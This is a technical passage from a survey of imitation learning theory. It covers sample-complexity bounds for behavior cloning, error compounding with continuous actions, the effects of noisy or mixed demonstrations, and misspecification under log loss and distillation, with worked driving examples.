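| | Same policy at every step | Separate policy for each step |
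|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | S ln A / N | HS ln A / N |
| Reward up to 1 per step | HS ln A / N | H²S ln A / N |

The bottom right cell is the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, and its rate matches theirs apart from the factor ln A. If the driver in the earlier example always made the same turn at a given junction, whatever the step, the learner could pool its records across steps. A hundred trips of ten steps would then supply 1,000 observations, and the expected missing mass would fall from 7.3% to 0.0009%.

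The guarantee is much more conservative than that, because the bound must hold for every environment. For 21 junctions, two turns and a total reward of up to 10, it takes about 1,460 trips to guarantee a loss of at most 1 with 95% confidence.

Most neural-network policies use the same parameters at every step, so the left column is usually closer to practice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* found that, in tests on the simulated Walker2d body and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's loss did not increase with the horizon once the rewards were rescaled. But sharing parameters does not always keep ln|Π| fixed. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) proves that, for agents whose decisions depend on the history, training on longer stretches of a demonstration increases the effective complexity of the policy.

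Random experts, such as the driver who turns left 80% of the time, are harder to imitate. The general guarantee then shrinks as 1/√N instead of 1/N. Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless prove a rate of SH² ln(N)/N for random experts, because they average the learner's return over all possible logs. Suppose a left turn saves a minute. The share of left turns in a log is right on average, so the average loss at that junction is zero. But a learner with 100 recorded turns typically gains or loses about 0.04 minutes relative to the driver. Averaging over logs cancels these errors, while a guarantee for one learner has to allow for them. (If the recorded actions are also noisy, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that a cost proportional to the horizon can remain even with online access to the expert.)

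### Continuous actions

All these guarantees require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do this when it chooses between turning left and right, but not when it chooses a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example in which a learner's average error is about 1/N, yet its action equals the expert's with probability zero.

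Small errors in a continuous action can then grow exponentially. A simple system, adapted from one of theirs, shows how. Let x_t be a car's distance from the center of its lane and u_t the steering correction, with

x_{t+1} = ±1.05 x_t + u_t.

The learner does not know the sign and may be unable to infer it from the demonstrations, because an expert who stays exactly in the center never has to correct anything. If the learner steers by u = kx, each step multiplies the distance by 1.05 + k if the sign is positive and by −1.05 + k if it is negative. Setting k = −1.05 removes the error in the first case but more than doubles it at every step in the second. No value of k keeps both multipliers below 1.05 in size, so an error of one millimeter can grow to 13 centimeters in 100 steps.

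This car would drift even without the learner's errors. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is more surprising because it covers systems in which disturbances die out both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The environment has two possible versions, and the demonstrations look the same in both. Any smooth policy that copies the expert in the directions the demonstrations cover must react in the remaining direction in a way that makes at least one version unstable.

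In this construction, a learner can reach a training error of order N^(−s/k), where k is the number of variables in the function it has to learn and s describes how smooth that function is. But when the learner acts, its error is at least of order 1.05^H × N^(−s/k), up to a fixed ceiling. This lower bound holds for every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If the system may be unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor becomes 2^H, whatever type of policy the method returns.

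A cloned policy's validation loss can fall during training while its error in use rises, as happened in a simulation of the stable construction. In that simulation, random actions did better than every learned policy tested, because the system recovers from random disturbances but not from consistently wrong feedback.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the exponential growth disappears if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's control is stabilizing. *Action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations of the state, also helped in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies in response to Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds.

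It is less clear why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares it with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an earlier state. The two performed about equally well, so making fewer decisions cannot be the whole explanation. The paper also proves that chunks of k actions can still multiply errors by about (k + 1)^(H/k) over H steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million for single actions, 1,296 for chunks of five and 121 for chunks of ten. Guarantees for chunking also assume that the system is stable to a known degree. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) points out that earlier analyses did not measure this stability, and that it may differ between a robot arm in free space and one touching an object.

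Another option is to round actions to a finite set, so that exact matches become possible again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the error then grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the action probabilities change gradually from state to state. An ordinary smooth deterministic policy does not meet the second condition. Rounding also adds an error that more demonstrations do not remove.

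### Practice without the expert

An adversarial imitation learner can make up for having few demonstrations by practicing in the environment. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* analyzes a learner that has N demonstrations and runs K episodes of its own without seeing rewards. In each round, the learner looks for a reward function that separates the expert's behavior from its own. It also fits a transition model to its experience, then plans a policy using the most favorable model that is still plausible.

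Suppose the total reward is at most 1 and the learner may lose at most ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, it needs

N ≈ σ_E² ln G/ε² demonstrations,

where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return and G is the number of candidate reward functions. The number of practice episodes also grows as 1/ε², multiplied by a factor that depends on how complex the environment might be. The paper proves that no algorithm can need fewer than order σ_E²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case. When demonstrations are few, its number of practice episodes is also optimal up to logarithmic factors.

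For a random expert, the corresponding bound for behavior cloning has ln|Π| in place of ln G. With ten plausible rewards and 2^21 plausible policies, the adversarial bound would be about six times smaller, ignoring constants. With only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. Cloning does better when the expert is simple and deterministic but the environment is random. The number of demonstrations it needs then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², because it only has to match actions, while the adversarial learner has to match how often the expert reaches each state.

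These bounds are consistent with the result that queries cannot help, because the learner there has only N episodes in total. Here it gets K extra episodes, from which it can learn the transitions and come closer to a learner that already knows them.

The paper's experiments used 64 demonstrations and three runs per method. The average returns were:

| Body | Expert | Behavior cloning | Ho and Ermon's method | OPT-AIL | Model-based method |
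|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

On Humanoid, behavioral cloning earned 6% of the expert's return and the model-based method earned 99%. All the adversarial methods involved practice in the environment, so practice alone does not explain the gap between returns of 2,014 and 5,816. The learned model probably matters too.

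### Missing the policy and losing return

Nearly all the bounds above concern return, so even a return of 99% does not show that the learner found the expert's policy. A learner can also stay close to the expert's policy yet lose much of the return. In the town with the closed yard, a learner with 100 recorded trips matches the driver on more than 96% of turns but loses 31% of the return on a 20-step trip.

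Some methods aim only to match the expert's return. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that estimate how much future reward each action will bring instead of copying the expert's choices. If such a learner can query the expert in the states it reaches, it can match the expert's return even if it cannot represent the expert's policy. Without queries, an important group of these methods can fall short of the expert even with infinitely many demonstrations.

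For methods that copy actions, the gap due to scarcity closes as demonstrations are added, provided that they are clean and the policy class contains the expert. Halving the bound takes twice as many demonstrations where the loss shrinks as 1/N, and four times as many where it shrinks as 1/√N. With continuous actions, the gap may close too slowly to matter in practice. For a horizon of H = 100, the factor 1.05^H is about 131. If the error shrinks as N^(−s/k), offsetting that factor takes 131 times as many demonstrations when s = k = 2, but about 300 million times as many when s = 2 and k = 8.

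Under the KL divergence, more data closes the gap between the learner and the expert only if the learner pools it instead of estimating from small separate batches. Even with a long, pooled log, the learner keeps its default in states that the expert never visits. Its policy there can differ from the expert's forever, but this doesn't reduce its return unless an error or a disturbance takes it to one of those states.

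## What policy does a learner converge to when the demonstrations are noisy?

With unlimited data, a cloning learner converges to the policy that generated its demonstrations, including any mistakes. Adding noisy demonstrations therefore brings it closer to the noisy policy that produced them, which may differ from the expert's. Some noise leaves the average demonstrated action equal to the expert's and only slows convergence. Other noise changes the policy the learner converges to, by an amount that depends on how the noise arises and how much there is.

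Let p(a | s) be the probability that the log records action a when it records state s. Up to a constant, the cloning penalty is the KL divergence from the data to the policy, so its average at s is smallest when π = p. A cloning learner therefore converges to p if the policy class contains p. A mirror-descent learner that pools its data also converges to p, because its estimates do.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, with N demonstrations, the KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the cloned policy's shrinks roughly as 1/N. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner approaches those mistakes at the same rate. According to *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot that treats what its human teachers did as what they meant to do learns to imitate their errors.

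### Randomly replaced actions

Suppose the expert chooses each action with probability 1 − q, and some other source ν, such as a slip of the hand, chooses it with probability q. If q is the same in every state, the limit is

(1 − q)π_E + qν.

Suppose a driver picks one of two options 80% of the time, but a coin flip replaces one in five of the driver's choices. The learner then converges to picking that option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. A driver who picked it 74% of the time, with no noise, would lead the learner to the same policy, so that policy alone does not identify the expert's.

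Six percentage points matter because errors accumulate over a trajectory. If the expert always makes the same choice in a given state and every replacement is wrong, a trajectory of H steps is free of errors with probability (1 − q)^H. At q = 0.05, that is 36% for 20 steps and about 8% for 50. A learner that has reached the limit has the same probability of completing a trajectory without error. In the town with the closed yard, where one wrong turn ends all reward, it earns 12.2 on a 20-step trip, while the driver earns 20. The learner with 100 clean trips earned 13.8, so in that town 100 clean trips produce a better learner than an unlimited number with 5% noise.

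Always taking the most probable action would remove these errors as long as q is below one half. But a learner imitating the 80% driver would then never turn right.

Replacement noise can slow learning as well as change the policy the learner converges to. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* trained a small language model to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. The expert's digits were replaced by random ones at a rate of 0.2, and after the first wrong digit all later digits were random. A random digit is right one time in seven, so only about 0.3% of the demonstrations contain no error, and about 81% of all the digits come after an error and carry no information about the sum. A learner that had converged would give the correct next digit a probability of 83% if its total so far was correct, and it would add perfectly if it always wrote the most probable digit. In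 the experiment, however, behavior cloning learned nothing even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

A second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made the teacher noisy by raising its *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. The teacher solved 60% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so temperature 4 would turn the 80% driver into a 59% driver. A student that reached the limit and always picked the most probable token would therefore make the same choices as a teacher that always picked its most probable token. The cloned student picked the most probable tokens but also solved nothing. It was smaller than its teacher and may have been unable to copy it exactly. Another likely reason is that text written at temperature 4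 soon turns into nonsense, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how the teacher continues a sensible solution.

### A mixture of good and bad demonstrators

Random replacement affects every state equally. A log that combines trips by two drivers does not, because the drivers go to different places. Suppose the expert supplies a share 1 − q of the recorded steps and a bad driver with policy π_B supplies the rest. Let d_E(s) and d_B(s) be the shares of their time that the two drivers spend in state s. The log then contains state s with action a with probability

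(1 − q) d_E(s) π_E(a | s) + q d_B(s) π_B(a | s).

Dividing by the total probability of s gives the limit,

w(s) π_E(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π_B(a | s),

where w(s) = (1 − q) d_E(s) / [(1 − q) d_E(s) + q d_B(s)].

The weight on the expert thus varies from state to state. With q = 0.1, it could be:

| Junction | Expert's visits | Bad driver's visits | Weight on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both drivers' routes | 20% | 20% | 90% |
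| Mostly on the expert's route | 20% | 1% | 99% |
| Mostly on the bad driver's route | 1% | 20% | 31% |
| Only on the bad driver's route | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The learner copies the bad driver completely at the last junction, even though nine tenths of the data come from the expert. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) derives this limiting policy for adversarial methods that match occupancy measures. The printed formula weights the policies by how often each demonstrator visits a state-action pair, but the weights must depend only on the state. Otherwise, at a junction where the two drivers always disagree, both turns would have probability 1.

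The effect on return is milder. The limit policy has the same occupancy measure as the log, which is a mixture of the expert's and the bad driver's. Return is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so the learner's expected return is 1 − q times the expert's plus q times the bad driver's. In the town with the closed yard, suppose 5% of the trips come from someone who drives into the yard at the first junction. A learner with a separate policy for each step then earns 19 on a 20-step trip, compared with 12.2 when 5% of the expert's individual turns are wrong. The loss is smaller because the bad driver's errors all fall on a few trips, whereas random replacement puts every trip at risk at every step.

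*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats the demonstrator's unrecorded identity as a hidden common cause of states and actions. In driving, the demonstrator's identity affects both where the car is and what the driver does there, so the state predicts the action partly because it indicates who is driving.

### Competent experts with different aims

Pooling demonstrations can also do harm when every demonstrator is competent. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who are each *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. It proves that cloning the pooled data can produce a policy that is worse than some other policy on every objective, even with unlimited data.

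The proof needs only one state and three actions. Suppose the left road scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, the right road scores 0 and 1, and the middle road scores 5/6 on both. One expert always goes left and the other always goes right. With equal amounts of data from each, the learner goes left half the time and right half the time. It averages 1/2 on both objectives, which is worse than always taking the middle road, which neither expert takes.

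The result for mixtures implies that, with equal shares of data from the two experts, this learner's return on each objective is the average of the experts' returns. On average, it therefore does as well as someone who picks one of the experts at random for each trip, but it misses any compromise that beats this average on both objectives.

How much that matters depends on the environment. One of the paper's test environments is a Y-shaped maze with gold at the end of one branch and a gem at the end of the other. Each step in the 20-cell stem carries a 10% risk of ending the trip with nothing. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that the pooled learner dithers at the fork because the experts disagree only there, but the experts also disagree inside the branches. Trips start anywhere, so an expert seeking gold sometimes starts in the gem branch and heads back, while one seeking the gem walks on.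 If the experts disagreed only at the fork, the learner would choose a branch once and walk to its end.

Based on the expected visits, a pooled learner in the first cell of the gem branch turns back about 36% of the time. It reaches each treasure on 33.6% of trips, while a policy that chooses evenly at the fork and never leaves a branch would reach each on 34.9%. The pooled learner is therefore slightly worse on both objectives.

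In this maze and two other grid worlds, the pooled learner stayed off the Pareto front as the dataset grew, while learners that cloned each expert separately converged to it. In one of the other environments, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine must trade off the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. There the pooled learner chose at random wherever the experts disagreed, whereas the nearest Pareto-optimal policy chose at random in only one state.

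### Independent errors in recorded actions

Some noise does not change the average action. Suppose the action is a steering angle, and each recorded angle is the expert's angle plus an error that averages zero and is independent of everything else. A learner that minimizes squared error converges to the mean recorded angle in each state, which equals the expert's mean angle.

The errors only increase the number of demonstrations this learner needs. If the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees for the expert's angle and 1.2 degrees for the error, it is 1.3 degrees for the recorded angles. Estimating the mean to a given accuracy then takes nearly seven times as many demonstrations as it would without the errors.

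A learner that fits the whole distribution of angles also finds the right mean, but it copies the spread of the noisy demonstrations. Its steering varies 2.6 times as much as the expert's, however much data it receives. If the Gaussian noise in Han and colleagues' locomotion tests was added to the actions, it would have widened the limit policy in the same way.

Recording can bias even the mean in two ways. Suppose the expert holds the wheel at its limit of 30 degrees, the errors are 2 degrees either way, and the log cannot record more than 30. The recorded angles are then 28 and 30, which average 29. Errors in the recorded state also bias the learner. If the car's recorded position contains an independent error with the same variance as the true position, linear regression gives only half the expert's response to position, because half the variance in the recorded position is unrelated to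 the expert's steering.

An error may affect the car as well as the log, for instance when the driver's hand shakes. If each shake is independent of the ones before, the learner still recovers the expert's mean action in the states that the demonstrations cover. The extra movement can help by showing how the expert recovers from disturbances. However, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* gives an example in which noisy trajectories miss the expert's usual state. The expert cancels any displacement in one step, so without noise it reaches its target and stays there. With noise, its displacement from the target at each step equals the latest random push. In many dimensions, nearly all of these pushes have about the same length, so the positions lie in a thin shell around the target. A learner can fit the expert perfectly on the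 shell and still act wrongly at the target.

### Noise that lasts more than one step

Noise misleads a learner most when it persists from one step to the next. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car to the left and is still blowing at the next step. By then the car is left of center, so in the log, being left of center is correlated with being pushed further left. Because the learner attributes both the push and the steering to the driver, it underestimates how much the driver corrects.

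Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, model this with disturbances that each affect two successive actions:

a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}.

The disturbances u are independent and average zero. But u_{t−1} was also part of the previous action, which helped determine the current state s_t. The state therefore predicts u_{t−1}, and squared-error cloning converges to

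π_E(s_t) + E[u_{t−1} | s_t].

A linear example shows how large the second term can be. Let s_t be the car's distance from the center of its lane, with s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t, and let the expert steer by −ks_t for some k between 0 and 2. The position then follows

s_{t+1} = (1 − k)s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}.

Write σ² for the variance of each disturbance and V for the long-run variance of the position. The previous action passes u_{t−1} directly into s_t, and nothing earlier contains it, so the covariance of u_{t−1} and s_t is σ². The variance has to reproduce itself from one step to the next:

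V = (1 − k)²V + 2σ² + 2(1 − k)σ².

The last term is there because s_t and u_{t−1} are correlated. The solution is V = 2σ²/k. The best linear prediction of u_{t−1} from s_t therefore has slope σ²/V = k/2, and the regression finds a slope of

−k + k/2 = −k/2.

The learner corrects half as strongly as the expert. More data makes the estimate of −k/2 more precise but does not move it toward −k.

The answer doesn't depend on the strength of the wind either. Only the wind moves the car off center in this example, so a weaker wind causes smaller displacements that are just as informative about the wind. Independent bumps in the road would reduce the bias in the slope. With k = 1, bumps with eight times the variance of u would reduce it from 0.5 to 0.1.

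When the learner drives, its weaker correction lets the car stray farther from the center. V is inversely proportional to k, so in the same wind a car with half the expert's correction has twice the variance and typically strays about 41% farther than the expert's car. Swamy and colleagues describe the same danger for a drone that learns from a pilot on a windy day and then swerves more than the pilot did.

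The longer each disturbance lasts, the less the learner corrects. For k = 1, if each disturbance affects n successive actions equally, the same calculation gives a slope of −1/n. With gusts that last ten steps, the learner makes a tenth of the expert's correction. If each disturbance instead reverses at the next step, the slope is −1.5, and the learner overcorrects.

Persistence alone does not cause the bias. If a faulty steering sensor added a slowly drifting error to the recorded actions without affecting the car, the error would be independent of the state, and regression would still find the right slope.

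Letting the learner see the full history does not help either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) shows that a learner with the full history converges to the expert's average action plus the part of the noise that the history predicts. Because the history includes the current state, it predicts the noise at least as well as the state alone does.

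Their analysis also covers facts that the expert could see but the log omits. Without persistent noise, the learner then settles on the expert's average action given what the log contains. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which a cloned policy cannot match the demonstrator's performance because the log omits the deceleration of the car in front.

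In 2022, Swamy and colleagues tested their account on simulated lunar lander, HalfCheetah and Ant environments. They added fresh Gaussian noise to each action of a trained expert, plus the noise from the previous step. In all three environments, behavior cloning matched the expert's intended actions less closely than two methods that use earlier states to separate out the noise. Those methods nearly matched the expert's performance on HalfCheetah and Ant, given enough data.

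The lander result is weaker evidence for a biased limit, because cloning's disadvantage there was largest with little data, whereas a bias in the limit should remain as data accumulates. The added noise had exactly the form the theory assumes, so the tests cannot show how common such noise is in real recordings. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this noise may explain a fault several earlier groups had observed, in which cloned policies keep repeating their previous action when they should change it.

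## What happens when the learner cannot represent the expert?

Even with unlimited clean demonstrations, a cloning learner recovers the expert's policy only if its policy class Π contains that policy. Otherwise the class is *misspecified*, and the learner converges to the policy in Π closest to the expert's. Which policy is closest depends on the divergence that training minimizes and usually on the order of its arguments.

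Misspecification can arise because the learner perceives or moves differently from the expert. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, mention hand gestures at intersections, which human drivers recognize but a learner may not, and robots whose bodies cannot copy a person's movements exactly. Engineers also create misspecification deliberately when they train a small network to imitate a large one.

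### Two ways around an obstacle

Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The action is the car's position as it passes, in meters from the obstacle's center, and the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5. The expert's positions form two Gaussians, centered at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The learner can represent only a single Gaussian, with any mean and standard deviation.

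Behavior cloning minimizes KL(expert ‖ learner), a divergence that heavily penalizes the learner for giving low probability to anything the expert does. A single Gaussian can cover both of the expert's routes only by also covering the space between them. The best fit has the expert's overall mean, 0, and overall variance, 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, so the learner aims for the middle of the obstacle.

When the learner's distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence, the penalty falls on actions that the learner takes and the expert rarely does. If the expert's actions form two well-separated groups, the best Gaussian therefore covers only one of them.

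| Learner's mean and standard deviation | KL, expert first | KL, learner first | Chance of hitting the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.02 | 0.94 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 1 and 0.2 | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.6% |

The one-sided learner and the expert both hit the obstacle 0.6% of the time, so the learner drives as safely as the expert even though its policy is different. A cloning learner with its standard deviation fixed at 0.2 would still choose a mean of 0 and hit the obstacle 99% of the time.

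Putting the learner first has its own risk, because the learner can drop rare behavior with almost no penalty. The penalty for leaving out a maneuver that the expert uses 1% of the time is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, even if the expert uses it to avoid a crash.

### Where mirror descent settles

Han and colleagues put the learner first, so with the KL divergence and a single Gaussian, their method would pick a side. They also restrict every update to policies in Π. Without that restriction, the update moves to a weighted average in the dual coordinates, which we can call π̃. Expanding the divergences shows that

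η_t D_Ω(π‖π̄_t) + (1 − η_t) D_Ω(π‖π_t) = D_Ω(π‖π̃) + a constant.

The restricted update therefore chooses the policy in Π with the smallest D_Ω(π‖π̃), which is the *Bregman projection* of π̃ onto Π.

The resting point is a projection too. Let m be the dual mean of the long-run estimates. By the earlier decomposition, the learner's expected cost at a state is D_Ω(π‖m) plus the variance of the estimates, which does not depend on π. The fixed point π* is therefore the policy in Π that minimizes D_Ω(π‖m). If Π contains m, then π* = m, which is the fixed-point condition from before. Otherwise ∇Ω(π*) no longer equals the average of ∇Ω(π̄). For a convex Π, an inequality replaces the equation:

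⟨∇Ω(π*) − ∇Ω(m), π − π*⟩ ≥ 0 for every π in Π.

The estimates still pull the learner away from π* on average, but no policy in Π lies in a direction that would lower the cost.

Han and colleagues' claim that the fixed point is unique holds when Π is convex, but the set of Gaussians is not convex, because a mixture of two Gaussians is generally not Gaussian. In the obstacle example, the learner has two equally good fixed points, and its starting position or the noise in its estimates determines which one it reaches.

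Suppose a learner at the junction can turn left at most 75% of the time, and its estimates are 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance. Their dual mean under the KL divergence is 0.821, so π* is 0.75. A learner with a step size of 1 jumps between 0.70 and 0.75 and averages 0.725, because the cap restricts only its upward moves. Smaller steps bring the learner closer to 0.75. With a restricted policy class, the update therefore leaves π* unchanged on average only in the limit of small steps.

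### One condition for two problems

Han and colleagues treat an expert outside Π and estimates that never settle as a single general case, in which the lowest expected cost is positive. That lowest cost is

D_Ω(π*‖m) + E[D_Ω(m‖π̄)].

The first term comes from the limits of the policy class, and the second comes from scatter in the estimates. Either term can make the total positive, but they require different step sizes.

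Suppose a driver turns left 90% of the time, the estimate of that probability is 0.9 at every step, and the learner has the 75% limit. The lowest cost is then about 0.092, all of it due to misspecification. If the learner starts from an even chance and uses a constant step size of 0.5, its log-odds rise from 0 to 1.099, which is the 75% limit, and stay there. The step size doesn't need to shrink here because there is no noise to average out, although Han and colleagues state in their first theorem that the steps must shrink to zero whenever the lowest cost is positive.

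They also infer in Proposition 1 that the cost must be positive because the expert is outside Π. This does not follow either. If a fixed log shows the same driver at 70%, the learner can match the log exactly and have zero cost, even though it cannot represent the driver.

An engineer who sees the training loss level off above zero should therefore check whether the expert estimate is still changing. If it is, smaller steps may help. If it has stopped, the remaining loss comes from the policy class, and only a richer class will reduce it.

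### How log loss amplifies misspecification

The learner's errors depend on more than the projection at each state, because one network usually handles every state and has to accept larger errors in some states to reduce errors in others. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with the logarithmic penalty can lead to a bad tradeoff, and that the resulting harm grows with the horizon. Its main application is language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is behavior cloning with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

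They measure the difference between two policies by the squared *Hellinger distance* between their distributions of whole trajectories, Σ(√p − √p′)², where p and p′ are the probabilities of a trajectory under each policy. They then look for guarantees of the form

learner's squared distance from the expert ≤ C × (smallest squared distance in Π) + (a term that vanishes with more data).

If Π contains the expert, the smallest distance is zero, and cloning has the horizon-free guarantee described earlier. Otherwise, the *approximation factor* C measures how much worse the learner can be than the best policy in its class, even with unlimited data.

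One of their proofs uses a class of two policies, which we can translate into driving. A driver makes trips of 100 turns. Every turn is a left, except on snowy days, when every turn is a right. It snows on 0.1% of trips and rains on 23%. Policy A is perfect except in snow, where it has only a 10% chance of turning right at each turn. Policy B is perfect except in rain, where it gets the first turn wrong 20% of the time.

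| | Trips with a wrong turn | Average log penalty per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.1% | 0.230 |
| Policy B | 4.6% | 0.051 |

Log loss is lower for B than for A, even though B fails 46 times as often. On a snowy trip, A almost certainly makes a mistake in its first few turns, which is enough to fail the trip under a pass-or-fail reward. But training scores A along the driver's recorded path and adds a penalty of ln 10 for each of the 100 turns. If trips had 200 turns, A's penalty would double while its failure rate stayed almost the same, so log loss could still be lower for a policy that failed twice as often as B does now.

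In general, the factor for log loss grows in proportion to H ln W, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a learner's. Without a limit on W, no finite factor holds, because the penalty can be infinite if a learner gives zero probability to even one action the expert might take.

### What better algorithms can avoid

The amplification is avoidable in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C that does not depend on the horizon. It compares policies two at a time on whole trips. If A and B give a recorded trip probabilities p_A and p_B, the trip counts against A by

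(√p_B − √p_A) / (√p_B + √p_A).

This score always lies between −1 and 1, so a snowy trip counts against A by at most 1 instead of 230. Each rainy trip counts in A's favor by about 0.056. Weighted by how often they occur, the rainy trips contribute 0.0128 in A's favor and the snowy trips at most 0.001 against it, so the ρ-estimator correctly chooses A.

The method is hard to compute for a large policy class because it has to find the policy whose strongest rival beats it by the least, using products of probabilities over entire trajectories. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore also look for small changes to log loss that would help. If the expert's probabilities are available, as they often are when one language model learns from another, mixing a small share of them into the learner's probabilities before taking the logarithm replaces ln W with roughly ln(Hn) for n demonstrations. Their basic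 guarantee also worsens in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Training several policies on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with the ρ-estimator removes this factor with little computation, because the final comparison involves only a few policies.

These repairs leave C roughly proportional to H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that fits the steps one at a time can do better in the worst case, even if it knows the expert's policy exactly. The best-in-class error in the proof's example is only 2^(−H), so the example establishes the factor but doesn't show that the resulting loss is large. The snowy-day example is better evidence that the loss can matter in practice.

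More elaborate algorithms also face a limit. Rohatgi and colleagues study models that choose each token by applying a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that if learning parities with noise, a standard problem from cryptography, is hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm for these models can guarantee a factor of e^((ln H)^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. This factor grows more slowly than any power of H.

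That does not rule out a factor such as √H. With two possible tokens and bounded weights, the paper's algorithm achieves a factor of about H/K by learning blocks of K tokens together, but its running time grows steeply with K. Setting K = H^(1/3) gives a factor of H^(2/3), with a running time exponential in roughly H^(2/3). All these limits are for the worst case, so results may be much better for a particular model and dataset.

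### When distance is the wrong measure

The ρ-estimator needs only recorded demonstrations, so in principle a learner can get close to the nearest policy without any interaction. But the nearest policy need not earn the highest return. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), for example, measures distance strictly, defining misspecification as the probability that a deterministic policy ever departs from a deterministic expert during a trajectory. If the expert always passes the obstacle on the left and the learner can only pass on the right, this probability is 1, though both drivers may arrive safely.

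*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between distance and performance in language models. The study compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller student trained on its outputs. On AIME mathematics competition problems, the two models' distributions of response lengths alone differed by 30% in total variation (on a scale from 0 to 100%), but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

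Zhang and colleagues argue that interaction helps a restricted learner find a good policy that the expert seldom demonstrates. Suppose 99% of an expert's solutions use a method too hard for the student, and 1% use a simpler one the student could learn. The student's best policy uses the simple method every time, 100 times as often as the expert does. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs grows in proportion to this ratio, even when each problem takes a single step, so errors cannot compound.

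An interactive learner can instead propose its own solutions and query the probability that the expert assigns to them. The relevant ratio is then between the learner's best policy and its own starting model. If that model already uses the simple method 20% of the time, the ratio is 5 instead of 100. The usual version of this approach, *on-policy distillation*, minimizes the KL divergence with the learner's policy as the first argument, as in the obstacle example where the learner picks a side.

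The expert's probabilities still have to favor the student's better options. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with actions (x, y) that earn a reward of 1 if y is at least 0. The expert is a Gaussian centered at (−2, 2), and the students are Gaussians of the same shape:

| Restriction on the student's center | Nearest center | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| x must be 0 | (0, 2) | 0.977 |
| x and y must be equal | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

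The second student could earn almost 1 by moving far along its line, but imitation stops it at the origin. How much reward a student loses here depends only on its restriction. Reversing the KL divergence would make no difference, because for Gaussians of the same shape both orders reduce to the squared distance between centers.

Their experiments fit this account but only partly test it. When the expert was the student's own base model further trained with reinforcement learning, cloning matched the expert and on-policy distillation added nothing. Cloning fell well short of a stronger expert from outside the student's model family, but that comparison did not include on-policy distillation from the same expert. In a separate test, on-policy distillation raised one student's AIME score from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher but only to 27.1% with another, so the choice of teacher matters as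 well as interaction.

### Practicing where the learner can go

A learner that must make mistakes can use the environment to find out which ones lower its return most. But practice is not generally guaranteed to be efficient. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound for environments with horizon H. Under this bound, the number of queries needed to get within 1/4 of the best return grows in proportion to the number of policies in the class, which can be as large as 2^H. The bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert how valuable each action is.

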